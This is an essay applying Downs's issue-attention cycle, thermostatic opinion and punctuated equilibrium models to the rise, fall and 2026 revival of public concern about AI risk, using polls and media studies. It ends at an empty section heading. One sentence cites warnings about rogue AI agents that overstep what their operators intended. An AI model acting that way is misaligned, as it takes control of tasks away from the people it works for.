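# Issue-attention cycles, thermostatic opinion and punctuated equilibrium as models of a revival in AI risk concern

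## Attention, concern, demand for regulation and policy

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale because people misuse it or lose control of it. Public interest in it rose sharply in 2023, fell over the next two years and rose again in 2026. Political scientists have three well-known models of how issues move in this way. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle describes five stages in which an issue gains and loses public attention while remaining largely unsolved. In Christopher Wlezien's thermostat model, demand for more policy falls when government supplies more of it and rises when government cuts back. In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium model, policy stays stable for long periods, with rare large changes.

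Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same month's round of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running series in which Americans name the biggest problem facing the country, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, a category wider than AI. These results can both be accurate, because people can be concerned about AI without considering it the country's biggest problem.

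### Four quantities

Attention, or salience, is how much of a limited agenda an issue takes up, whether the agenda is the public's, the news media's or a government's. Because the agenda is limited, an issue can lose attention merely because another gains it. For example, if the largest employer in a town with a crumbling bridge shuts down, the share of residents who name the bridge as the town's main problem could drop from 30% to 5%. Residents could still be as worried about the bridge as they were last year and still want the council to spend more on it, while the council spends the same amount as before.

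Concern is how worried people say they are when asked directly about an issue. A person can worry about several issues at once, so more concern about one need not mean less about another. A friend's story of a bad landing can make someone more nervous about flying without convincing them that air travel is the country's main problem or that the safety rules are too lax, and without changing those rules. Something similar happened with technology at work. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27%. Yet technology's share of the most-important-problem answers never rose above 1% between March and September 2026.

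Relative preference is whether people want more or less policy than they think they now have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, treated it as a subtraction:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the preferred level of policy, P is the policy in place, and R is the relative preference. Pollsters rarely observe P*. They ask whether the government is doing too little, too much or about the right amount, and the answers show the sign of the gap between P* and P but not the level of either. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews a September 2023 survey in which 60% of British respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% thought it was doing too much. Someone who wanted a labelling rule for chatbots and someone who wanted to halt the industry could both have answered "too little". For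 relative preference to move by itself, P* has to change while P does not. For example, if a neighbouring town opens its library on Sundays, people might start to want longer hours at their own, even though nobody is worried about libraries or thinks them the town's main problem.

Support for a particular measure differs slightly from demand for more regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed a requirement that AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. A respondent could still back that requirement after Congress enacted it, while one who had said "too little" might switch to "about right", which is the change the thermostat model describes.

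Policy output is what governments do, including the laws they pass, the money they appropriate and the agencies they set up. It can change without the public noticing. For example, a food regulator can tighten the limit for a pesticide residue without any change in shoppers' opinions. Such a technical rule does not contradict the thermostatic model, because Wlezien expected the public to respond where policy is clearly defined and people can easily learn about it.

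### How 73% and 1% fit together

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from how the questions were asked. Quinnipiac's interviewers raised the threat to survival themselves and asked respondents only how much it concerned them. The 73% combines 38% who were "very concerned" and 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and shows that answers to such questions depend on the choices offered. Many people choose a middle option when there is one, but in all five surveys more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

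It is much harder for an issue to score highly on Gallup's question. Mueller (1996), writing about how little attention Americans pay to foreign affairs, described the question as a sort of contest in which respondents pick one irritant out of everything in the news. Respondents may give more than one answer, though the question does not prompt them to, and the September 2026 answers add up to 133%.

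*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) models a person's most important problem as the issue with the highest score. The score is the issue's importance to that person multiplied by the degree to which it is a problem, meaning the gap between what the person wants and what the person gets. In a hypothetical example, someone gives prices an importance of 0.4 and sees a gap of 6, for a score of 2.4, and gives AI an importance of 0.2 and sees a gap of 9, for a score of 1.8. This person names prices. If everyone in the country felt the same way, AI would be everyone's second problem but would get 0% in a poll that allowed only one answer. If inflation then eased until the gap on prices was 3, prices would score 1.2 and everyone would name AI, although no one had changed their mind about AI.

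The effect also appears in real data. Wlezien tried to explain Gallup's series for 1973 to 2000 with two indicators, the state of the economy and how much Americans disliked Russia. When the economy worsened, mentions of defence and of miscellaneous other problems fell. The two indicators accounted for about 68% of the variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign, the group that would include AI. The analysis is rough because it has fewer than thirty yearly observations and its measure of foreign threat stops in 1994 (Wlezien carried the last value forward). But it is enough to rule out reading the 1% as a measure of how much Americans care about AI.

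Competition for public attention was strong in 2026. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in October. In Gallup's September round, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named the cost of living. The low figure still matters because politicians also have limited time, and an issue that is everybody's fifth worry can wait a long time for a vote.

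### Which model explains which quantity

Downs's cycle is a model of attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs dealt mostly with the public and said little about how government responds. They pointed out that it is not even clear whether people in Downs's third stage realize what progress will cost before or after the government acts.

The thermostatic model describes relative preference. It also covers policy output, since it includes politicians adjusting policy to what the public says it wants, but it mainly addresses gradual adjustment. Punctuated equilibrium addresses large and sudden changes in output. Baumgartner and Jones connect these changes with surges of attention and with changes in the policy image, the prevailing way people understand an issue (for instance, AI as a safety problem or as an economic race).

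None of the three models sets out to explain concern, but it enters the thermostatic model indirectly. Wlezien could not observe how much defence spending Americans preferred, so in his 1995 paper he used their dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in, reasoning that a more threatening rival would raise the preferred level. If worry about AI works the same way, which polls would have to show, a more worried public will want more regulation even if policy does not change.

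The models explain different quantities, so they conflict less often than one might think. All three would fit a case in which attention to AI faded, as Downs would expect, while most people still said that government does too little, because it had done little, and policy remained in one of its long stable periods.

### Three phases of concern

The first wave came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of the year President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain had hosted the first international summit on the subject.

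Over 2024 and 2025, heads of government, ministers and company chiefs shifted their focus towards competition, above all between the United States and China. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The title of the Paris summit a month later included the word "action" instead of the "safety" used for the British summit, and in July the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". Most of the public did not shift in the same way. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in August 2023, according to the review by Dreksler and colleagues, and 52% again in the June 2026 survey that Roser cites.

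Alarm about AI returned in 2026, while talk of an AI race continued. The Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its September results by citing recent warnings about rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and overstep what their operators meant them to do. In the same sentence, it mentioned a debate over safety versus economic advantage as the United States and China race to develop AI.

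### Revival, reversal and marginal persistence

A revival is a second rise in attention to AI risk after the decline of 2024 and 2025. A reversal is a revival that shifts the top priority of governments and leading figures from winning a competition to limiting risk. Marginal persistence is concern that continues in polls, statements and small measures without changing priorities.

Marginal persistence and a change in priorities are easiest to tell apart when safety conflicts with speed. A government shows marginal persistence if it funds a modest testing institute and signs a communiqué about responsible AI, but waives its own rules whenever a domestic company complains of falling behind. This can go on for decades. If the same government holds back a domestic company's model while a foreign rival releases an equivalent, its priorities have changed. A revival may end in either condition,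 and speeches in its first months will probably sound much the same either way.

Governments weighing an international agreement need to distinguish a passing revival of concern abroad from a real reversal. Suppose two states consider a limit on the most powerful AI systems, with inspections. Each gives up some speed as soon as the agreement takes effect, but gains safety only while the other side complies. If one state mistakes a passing revival for a reversal, it may find two years later that its partner has cut the inspectors' budget and resumed racing. A government that instead dismisses a real reversal as talk will miss the period in which its rival would have accepted terms.

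Treaties are slow, too, and Dreksler and colleagues list long timeframes and enforcement among the difficulties of international AI governance. A surge of attention can end before negotiations do. A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties. Polls that show goodwill towards the idea are of limited help here. In July 2023, after hearing arguments for each, 41% of US voters preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation and 24% preferred the reverse. This preference doesn't indicate what those voters would give up to get international regulation.

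### Models from US domestic policy

All three models were developed mainly from studies of US domestic policy. Downs wrote about American domestic problems, using ecology as his example, and Peters and Hogwood tested his idea on changes in the organization of the US federal government. Wlezien studied federal appropriations for defence and five social programmes. Baumgartner and Jones studied American policymaking, including the federal budget.

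Petersen later used Downs's cycle to explain why the public pays so little attention to international events and US foreign policy. Wlezien and Soroka noted that almost all research on the link between opinion and policy had dealt with the United States, and began to look for the same patterns in other countries. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model fits partisan issues, but that opinion on nonpartisan issues, and on those where society's values are slowly shifting, needs other models. It is not obvious that AI counts as partisan. In the June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a small gap by American standards.

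An agreement between states also depends on a foreign government, which is accountable to a different public or to none, and a model of one country's public and legislature doesn't naturally include it. Wlezien's work on defence spending comes closest because it allows for a rival abroad, but that rival made Americans want more arms. Fear of China could likewise raise demand for faster AI development while fear of AI raises demand for limits on it.

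## Downs's issue-attention cycle

Americans' interest in pollution surged within a few years around 1970, although pollution itself had changed much more slowly. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs tried to explain the surge and work out how long it would last. He argued that attention to most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence, which depends less on how bad a problem is than on how the public and the news media react to it.

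### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, something is badly wrong and a few experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people pay little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than when the public took an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

Alarmed discovery starts when dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, make the problem hard to ignore. Downs added that it can also start "for other reasons", so the model has no fixed trigger. People are frightened but confident that the country can deal with the problem quickly. Downs thought this optimism was typically American. Voters pressed politicians to say they could solve all problems, and assumed that enough effort would fix them without deep change in how society worked.

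The mood changes as people learn that a solution would require sacrifices as well as money, because many problems come from arrangements that a lot of people like. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of Americans buy them for the freedom to travel. Downs also gave the example of housing, where poor and black people could not get equal access to the suburbs unless upper-middle-class white people gave up the separation that most of them valued. New technology can sometimes remove the harm without such a sacrifice, and Downs observed that Americans at first expect a technological solution to nearly every problem.

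Interest then declines so gradually that it is hard to say when the decline begins. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018), a Brazilian review of research on the cycle, quotes Downs's view that the media move on once they see that their coverage threatens many people and bores even more. By then another problem is usually causing alarm, and it attracts more attention because it is new.

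In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional returns. It does not go back to where it started, though, because the agencies and programmes that government set up during the alarm usually survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for its "War on Poverty" in the 1960s. By 1972 poverty was no longer a central issue, but the office was still running programmes, some of them successful, on far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. Downs concluded that a problem which has been through the cycle almost always gets more attention, public effort and concern, on average, than one the public has not yet discovered. (The office itself lasted only a few more years. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975, although some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children,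 outlived it.)

### Which issues follow the cycle

Downs expected only some problems to go through these stages, and gave three conditions that make it likely. One is that a minority suffers much more from the problem than most people do. Downs said this minority is usually less than 15% of the population, which can still mean millions of people. The majority have no daily reminder of the problem and can easily stop thinking about it.

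Another condition is that the suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority. At the time, American law kept fuel tax revenue away from public transport. This suited car owners and the highway lobby, while poor people in cities went without decent buses and trains.

The remaining condition is that the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. While television showed riots every night, the public wanted to know what had caused them. Once the riots ended, or at least got less media coverage, interest in the underlying problems dropped sharply.

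Nearly everyone pays higher prices during inflation and notices them on every trip to the shops, so Downs's conditions give no reason to expect people to lose interest while prices are still rising. Many other issues are harder to classify, because Downs wrote only that issues in the cycle "generally possess to some degree" the three characteristics. Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs was ambiguous about how many issues the cycle covers, since he referred in one place to most key domestic problems and wrote in another that not all major social problems go through it.

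Pollution was one of the hard cases. Fortunato and Penteado report that Downs thought Americans had already started to realize what a cleaner environment would cost. They wanted houses, cars and appliances, which did much of the damage, and they would go on wanting them. Downs therefore expected the environment to reach the post-problem stage eventually, but more slowly than other issues, and gave five reasons:

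- Many kinds of pollution are easy to see and plainly threatening.
- Pollution threatens a large part of the population.
- The public can blame it on a few rich and powerful villains, who could supposedly pollute less if they chose to.
- A new anti-pollution industry would profit from the issue. Downs had already noticed companies with "eco" in their names.
- "Environmental improvement" is so vague that almost anyone can claim to be working for it, which keeps many different groups involved.

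The points about visible harm and the number of people under threat are exceptions to Downs's own conditions. So Downs was treating the conditions as matters of degree, where a worse fit means a slower decline. This makes the model more useful for comparing issues but harder to refute, because Downs did not say how much slower the decline should be.

Polls from the following years provide a partial test of Downs's cycle. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed about a decade of polling, focusing on questions that pollsters had repeated. Few people still mentioned pollution when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems. But support for environmental protection had lasted, and the institute concluded that it was more than a passing reaction to media coverage.

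Downs was therefore right that attention would fall. If anything, it fell sooner than one would expect for an issue with five reasons to last. The polls fit his explanation less well. People who are discouraged, bored or trying not to think about a problem should also become less keen on doing something about it, but on the whole Americans did not.

### What a surge leaves behind

Peters and Hogwood tested the claim that issues keep more attention after a surge than they had before it. They used the *United States Government Manual* to record every time the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all. They preferred this measure to budgets because spending can rise without any politician taking an interest, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit. They admitted that governments can rearrange offices without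 changing what the offices do, and that the Army Corps of Engineers changed its whole approach to the environment while its structure stayed much the same.

Almost every policy area had a decade of peak activity, but the peaks came at different times, and some were much clearer than others. The 1970s accounted for 67% of all events in environmental policy but only 29% in natural resources, which isn't far above the 20% that an even spread over five decades would give. An issue can apparently return forty years after its first surge, as natural resources had an earlier peak in the 1930s, with 26% of its events, before falling to 8% in the 1950s.

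Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak only where the peak fell in the middle of their period. In five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that the cycle is asymmetric, meaning that activity falls from its peak but stays above its level before the peak.

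Their tables support this less strongly than the average suggests. Defence and international affairs peaked in the 1940s with the Second World War, and Peters and Hogwood wrote that such crises do not go through the cycle as Downs meant it. Housing also peaked in the 1940s but did not gain, with 16 events in the 1930s and then 13, 20 and 16 in the three decades after its peak. Transport had slightly more events in the 1970s than in a typical decade before its 1960s peak, but the whole government was reorganizing more by then, and transport's share of all events was lower than in two of the three earlier decades. Welfare is the best domestic example, with 7 to 11 events per decade before its 1960s peak and 25 in the 1970s.

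Peters and Hogwood also found that governments often replace agencies, sometimes soon after founding them, whereas Downs wrote as though agencies simply carry on after the public loses interest. Replacements made up 38% of the events in commerce during the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s. Some replacements fix mistakes that a government made by doing too much too quickly. Others extend a programme that worked, or reflect a new government's priorities. Sometimes the original problem has gone away, as with some defence organizations after the Korean War.

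Once an agency exists, nobody has to argue any longer that the issue is the government's business, and the agency's staff and clients have jobs and benefits to defend. So it matters whether the public learns the cost of addressing the issue before or after the government acts. The surge in concern may leave very little behind if people lose heart before Congress has passed anything, but an agency that already exists will remain unless someone abolishes it.

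Peters and Hogwood compared their events with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 on the most important problem, to see whether public and government attention rose and fell together. Of the twelve areas that appeared in both, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public attention in seven and in the following decade in four, including the environment. The government's peak came first only in welfare. This fits the idea that governments respond to surges in public attention, but the evidence is rough. Decade averages cannot distinguish a response within a year from one that took nine. For part of the 1940s, Gallup asked about problems "other than winning the war", so Peters and Hogwood inferred, partly from common sense, that defence was the main problem of that decade.

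### Competition between issues

Two sociologists, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), built their account around competition from newer issues, which Downs had mentioned almost in passing. In their model, issues compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures and courts, and each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at one time.

The arenas also affect each other. A legislative hearing gives reporters a story, which gives another committee a reason to hold its own hearing, so attention can grow quickly. It stops growing when the arenas are full, when a rival issue displaces it or when the people promoting the issue run out of new ways to dramatize it. Hilgartner and Bosk expected this to produce a few problems that everyone has heard of, some moderately successful ones and a great many that hardly anyone notices.

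StarLink maize is a good example of a dramatic but badly timed story. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, analysed coverage of genetically modified crops in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from the first mention in 1978 to the end of 2004. In 2000 a laboratory hired by Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, found StarLink, a genetically modified variety that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Kraft recalled its taco shells across the country, and other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products. In December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that StarLink was in the human food supply.

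Coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record level, but it was still modest compared with coverage of other science and food stories at the time. Polls found little or no effect on public attention, and regulators made small changes at most. Yet the case seemed ideal for starting alarmed discovery, with a threat to ordinary families, a large company to blame and a possible cover-up.

Nisbet and Huge attributed this partly to the disputed presidential election that autumn, which took up most of the political news. They also pointed to federal decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s that had limited official debate to short-term risks to health and the environment. Those decisions left the issue with regulatory agencies, where few groups take part and technical arguments matter most. Editors therefore gave the StarLink story mostly to business and science reporters. If the argument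 had moved to Congress, more groups could have joined in and raised ethical and social objections.

These explanations are plausible, but they came after the event and cover only one technology in two newspapers, so nobody can say whether StarLink would have become a national scandal in a quieter year. The case does show that Downs's account of the trigger is incomplete, because he gave no way to tell which dramatic events will alarm the public and which won't.

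Fortunato and Penteado describe a similar complaint by McComas and Shanahan, who found support for the cycle in newspaper coverage of climate change but criticized Downs for looking only at an issue's features and ignoring the stories journalists build around it. Fortunato and Penteado think this is unfair, since Downs did discuss how the media behave. Both sides have a point, because Downs said why journalists drop an issue but very little about how they shape it while it is in the news.

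Competition and cost can produce the same decline in attention, but they have different implications for whether it will revive. Suppose attention to an issue halves in the year that a war begins. If the war pushed the issue aside, attention should recover when the war ends. If people lost interest because they learned what a solution would cost, attention would probably stay low after the war. Wlezien's finding that Americans mentioned other problems less when the economy worsened is evidence that competition matters. It doesn't rule out a role for cost, which none of these studies measured directly.

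### The shape of a surge

If Downs was right, attention should rise quickly and fall slowly. Researchers can check this without deciding which stage an issue is in, and several have looked for the cycle in Canadian data.

Michael Howlett studied attention to nuclear energy and acid rain in Canada between 1977 and 1992 and found little support for the cycle. Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, replied that Howlett's data, statistics and reading of the theories had major flaws, but accepted that the theories also had empirical problems. Howlett (1999) published a rejoinder in the same issue of the journal.

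Soroka later helped run a larger test. In *The Nature of Legislative Representation in Canada, Part 1*, Dyck, Blidook and Soroka (2005) collected about 19,000 oral questions that members of the Canadian House of Commons asked ministers between December 1988 and December 1999. They sorted the questions into 25 topics and used the length of each question and answer in the printed record to calculate each topic's monthly share of the discussion. They then plotted all of the roughly 2,300 month-to-month changes in a single chart.

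Suppose hospital waiting times take up 2% of the discussion, jump to 22% in the month after a scandal and then lose four percentage points a month for five months. This produces one change of +20 and five changes of −4. If most issues behave this way, a chart of the monthly changes will have a long tail of large increases and no matching tail of large decreases, which statisticians call a positive skew.

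Dyck and colleagues found a mild skew in the direction Downs's model predicts, but the chart looked fairly symmetrical, and they called it weak evidence for Downs. They had much stronger evidence for a different pattern, in which most changes are tiny and a few are very large in either direction. Parliament may also be a poor place to look for a slow decline. Questions get only 40 minutes a day, and opposition parties, which ask most of them, can drop a topic as soon as they find a better way to embarrass the government. The public may lose interest in an issue more gradually, as Downs described, but this study cannot show whether it does.

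### What the cycle can predict

A common objection is that researchers can identify Downs's stages only after attention has risen and fallen. A three-month fall in attention looks the same at the time whether it is the start of a long decline or a pause before the next alarming event. Downs did place a live issue in a stage in his 1972 essay and forecast what would happen next, and his forecast about attention turned out well. But this was a single forecast based on his own judgement, and another researcher would not know what to measure to place a different issue.

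A more serious weakness is that the model sets no time limits. Downs wrote only that the stages "may vary in duration", so a forecast that an issue will fade can never be proved wrong. If attention is still high after ten years, a supporter can say that the issue is moving slowly through the cycle. The best reply is that Downs's conditions still allow testable comparisons. If two issues surge in the same year, the one that hurts fewer people and produces less visible harm should fade first.

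Some issues, such as the economy, never fade for long. Downs can reasonably reply that a problem that hurts most people does not meet his conditions. But the same reply can protect the model from almost any counterexample, because someone can decide after an issue has lasted or faded whether too many people were suffering from it for the model to apply. To prevent this, researchers would have to score issues on the three conditions while attention is still high, then see whether it fades.

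None of the tests described here did so. Peters and Hogwood included every policy area, even defence, and Dyck and colleagues combined 25 topics, among them the economy. Their results may look weak partly because they mixed issues that Downs expected to follow the cycle with issues he did not. This is a reason to keep an open mind about the model, but not evidence for it.

According to Fortunato and Penteado, Howlett also objected that the "cycle" is a straight line, since public opinion passes through the stages in order and nothing brings the issue back to the beginning. This is correct. In Downs's account, an issue cannot return to the pre-problem stage, because the public has heard of it and the government has usually done something about it. Downs did say that an old issue may sporadically recapture attention or become attached to another problem that people care about more, but he did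 not say when this would happen, how large the second surge would be or whether it would go through the same stages. The cycle is therefore compatible with attention to AI risk either reviving or never reviving.

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith's 2015 reassessment of the essay covers related criticisms, including that Downs used too many stages, overlooked how links between issues can raise or lower attention, and neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. The last criticism matters most for a revival because agency staff publish reports, testify to legislators and talk to journalists, all of which can bring an issue back into the news. Downs saw that agencies survive but treated them mainly as remnants of the surge.

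The model makes three predictions that could fail. Attention should rise faster than it falls, an issue that meets the model's conditions should lose attention even if nobody has solved the problem, and attention should settle above its original level after the surge. The evidence for the first is weak, while pollution in the 1970s and some of Peters and Hogwood's policy areas give moderate support to the other two. Much of the rest of the model is descriptive, and its stages cannot be used to predict which event will start a surge, how long it will last or what the government will do in the meantime. Fortunato and Penteado note that Newig, who otherwise endorsed the cycle, made the same complaint about policy.

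Downs's most distinctive idea is that people lose interest because they learn what a solution would cost them, and this is also testable. A pollster could ask the same people every few months how much they think dealing with a problem would cost, and whether they would accept that cost themselves. If Downs was right, the expected cost should rise before attention falls, even in months with no large competing story.

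## Public attention to AI risk since 2023

No published study appears to have applied Downs's cycle to AI risk. Researchers have collected plenty of data on attention to AI, but for other purposes, such as explaining share prices or planning election campaigns. Most of these data cover AI in general or every AI risk at once, from biased hiring software to human extinction, and only a few studies measure attention to catastrophic risk separately.

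### AI in rankings of issues

Gallup's technology category never exceeded 1% between November 2025 and September 2026, according to figures that Gallup (2026) released in May and a later monthly table. It reached 1% in December, April, August and September, and was below half a percent in the other seven months. Gallup rounds its figures and usually interviews about a thousand people, so one or two extra respondents could account for the difference. In September, Gallup also recorded 1% each for the environment, abortion and crime, which are much older political issues.

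In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 1% of voters called artificial intelligence the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. These voters chose from a list that included AI. Gallup offers no list, so AI might score badly on its question partly because it doesn't come to mind, but Puck's results show that few voters choose it even when it is listed. They also show that AI is not a widely shared second worry hidden behind prices in Gallup's results, though it could still be many people's fifth or tenth.

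AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll about priorities for the coming year, gave respondents more freedom by letting them list up to five problems in their own words. AI was not among the ten most common answers; the tenth, taxes, got 13%. AP-NORC's polls did record a surge in concern about abortion. In 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, 2% named abortion as a top problem. The figure for abortion and women's rights was 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later. AI has had no comparable peak in these recent polls, although the Gallup and Puck figures begin too late to show whether it had a smaller one in 2023.

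The best evidence of a shift in public attention is Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of polling slides from early 2026. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance to voters had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue. The increase is less impressive because an issue that starts near the bottom has a lot of room to rise. Rankings this low are also unstable. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* used the firm's polling to describe AI as a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, whereas in Puck's poll AI ranked above abortion but below climate change.

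AI was not a top issue for voters ahead of the 2026 midterm elections either. In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). Some 29% named an economic issue, and fewer than 4% named AI. In the spring, 93% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected inflation to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 6% expected AI or data centres to be.

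Part of the reason may be that the parties had not yet divided over AI. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share for any of the twelve policy areas in the survey. When the parties do not visibly disagree, reporters have less conflict to cover and candidates have less reason to raise the subject.

Voters did have strong views about data centres. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in the autumn that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked such officials. But people can object to a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills or the landscape without having any opinion about whether AI could escape human control.

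### News, legislatures and company reports

Attention grew much faster in newspapers, legislatures and companies than in the polls. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI-related risks rose about 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. The category is broad, as one would expect in a study of share prices, and a business newspaper has reasons beyond public concern to cover an industry this large.

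Legislators also talked about AI more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21%. The 2024 total is still only about 25 mentions per country. The count also includes every kind of mention, so a promise to attract AI investment counts as much as a warning about extinction.

Companies reacted later. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 2.8% of the annual reports it examined mentioned AI as a risk in 2020, 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Incomplete data for 2026 suggest that the share is still rising. Much of the delay arose because most reports published in 2023 covered financial years that ended in 2022. Companies also have legal reasons to list possible risks, and may copy a warning from a competitor's report with little thought.

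These series do not show the decline that Downs's model predicts after a surge. Yet leaders turned from safety towards competition in 2024 and 2025. Both can be true because the total amount of talk about AI was growing. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 articles on AI in 2023, 30 of them about risk, and 500 in 2025, 75 of them about risk. The number of articles about AI risk would have grown two and a half times, but their share of AI coverage would have fallen from 30% to 15%. Someone who follows only AI news would think that attention to risk had declined, even though the newspaper was publishing more about it.

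### Catastrophic risk within AI coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release using FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe. Language of warning took up a much larger share of the later coverage. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what might happen or to whom. This makes it hard to count articles about catastrophic risk, since the danger could be a biased algorithm or the end of humanity.

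When researchers separated catastrophic risk from other concerns about AI, it usually received much less attention. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish newspaper opinion pieces by the type of risk they discussed. The number of pieces jumped from January 2023, and those on short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased more than those on long-term risks. One of the long-term pieces accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Most of the pieces made no central argument about risk.

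*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and summarize the harms in 42,853 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones.

Such rankings depend heavily on how researchers draw the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, used a different list that combined environmental and socioeconomic risks, and the combined category ranked first. Both studies also left out most of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls, so their results may reveal little about coverage in papers such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Still, *Disappointment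 or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) similarly found that three leading American dailies emphasized everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures.

Catastrophic risk therefore seems to have been a fairly small part of AI coverage even at its most prominent. None of these studies tracks the topic month by month through 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show it fading. The evidence that it faded comes from what leaders said and did, such as changing the summit's title, rather than from counts of coverage.

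### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Critics often argue that warnings of extinction from AI distract people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in 2025 with three online experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

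The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about future catastrophes.

This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and the distraction argument is more plausible for attention. If a legislative committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends three on extinction, it has seven left for everything else, however worried its members are about those other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

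*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the political agenda and concludes that the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. Attention to immediate AI problems has not decreased, and in some cases it grew alongside discussion of existential risk. This is reassuring, but present harms could gain attention as the whole subject grows and still gain less than they would have otherwise. Detecting that would require comparing similar legislatures or newspapers that gave extinction different amounts of space.

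*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction will not build the popular movement that its authors want. AI's low rankings among public priorities and the strong feelings about data centres fit that view. However, the paper also lists *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the works that raised an issue's salience, so catastrophe can evidently hold people's attention if someone dramatizes it well enough.

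### The events of 2026

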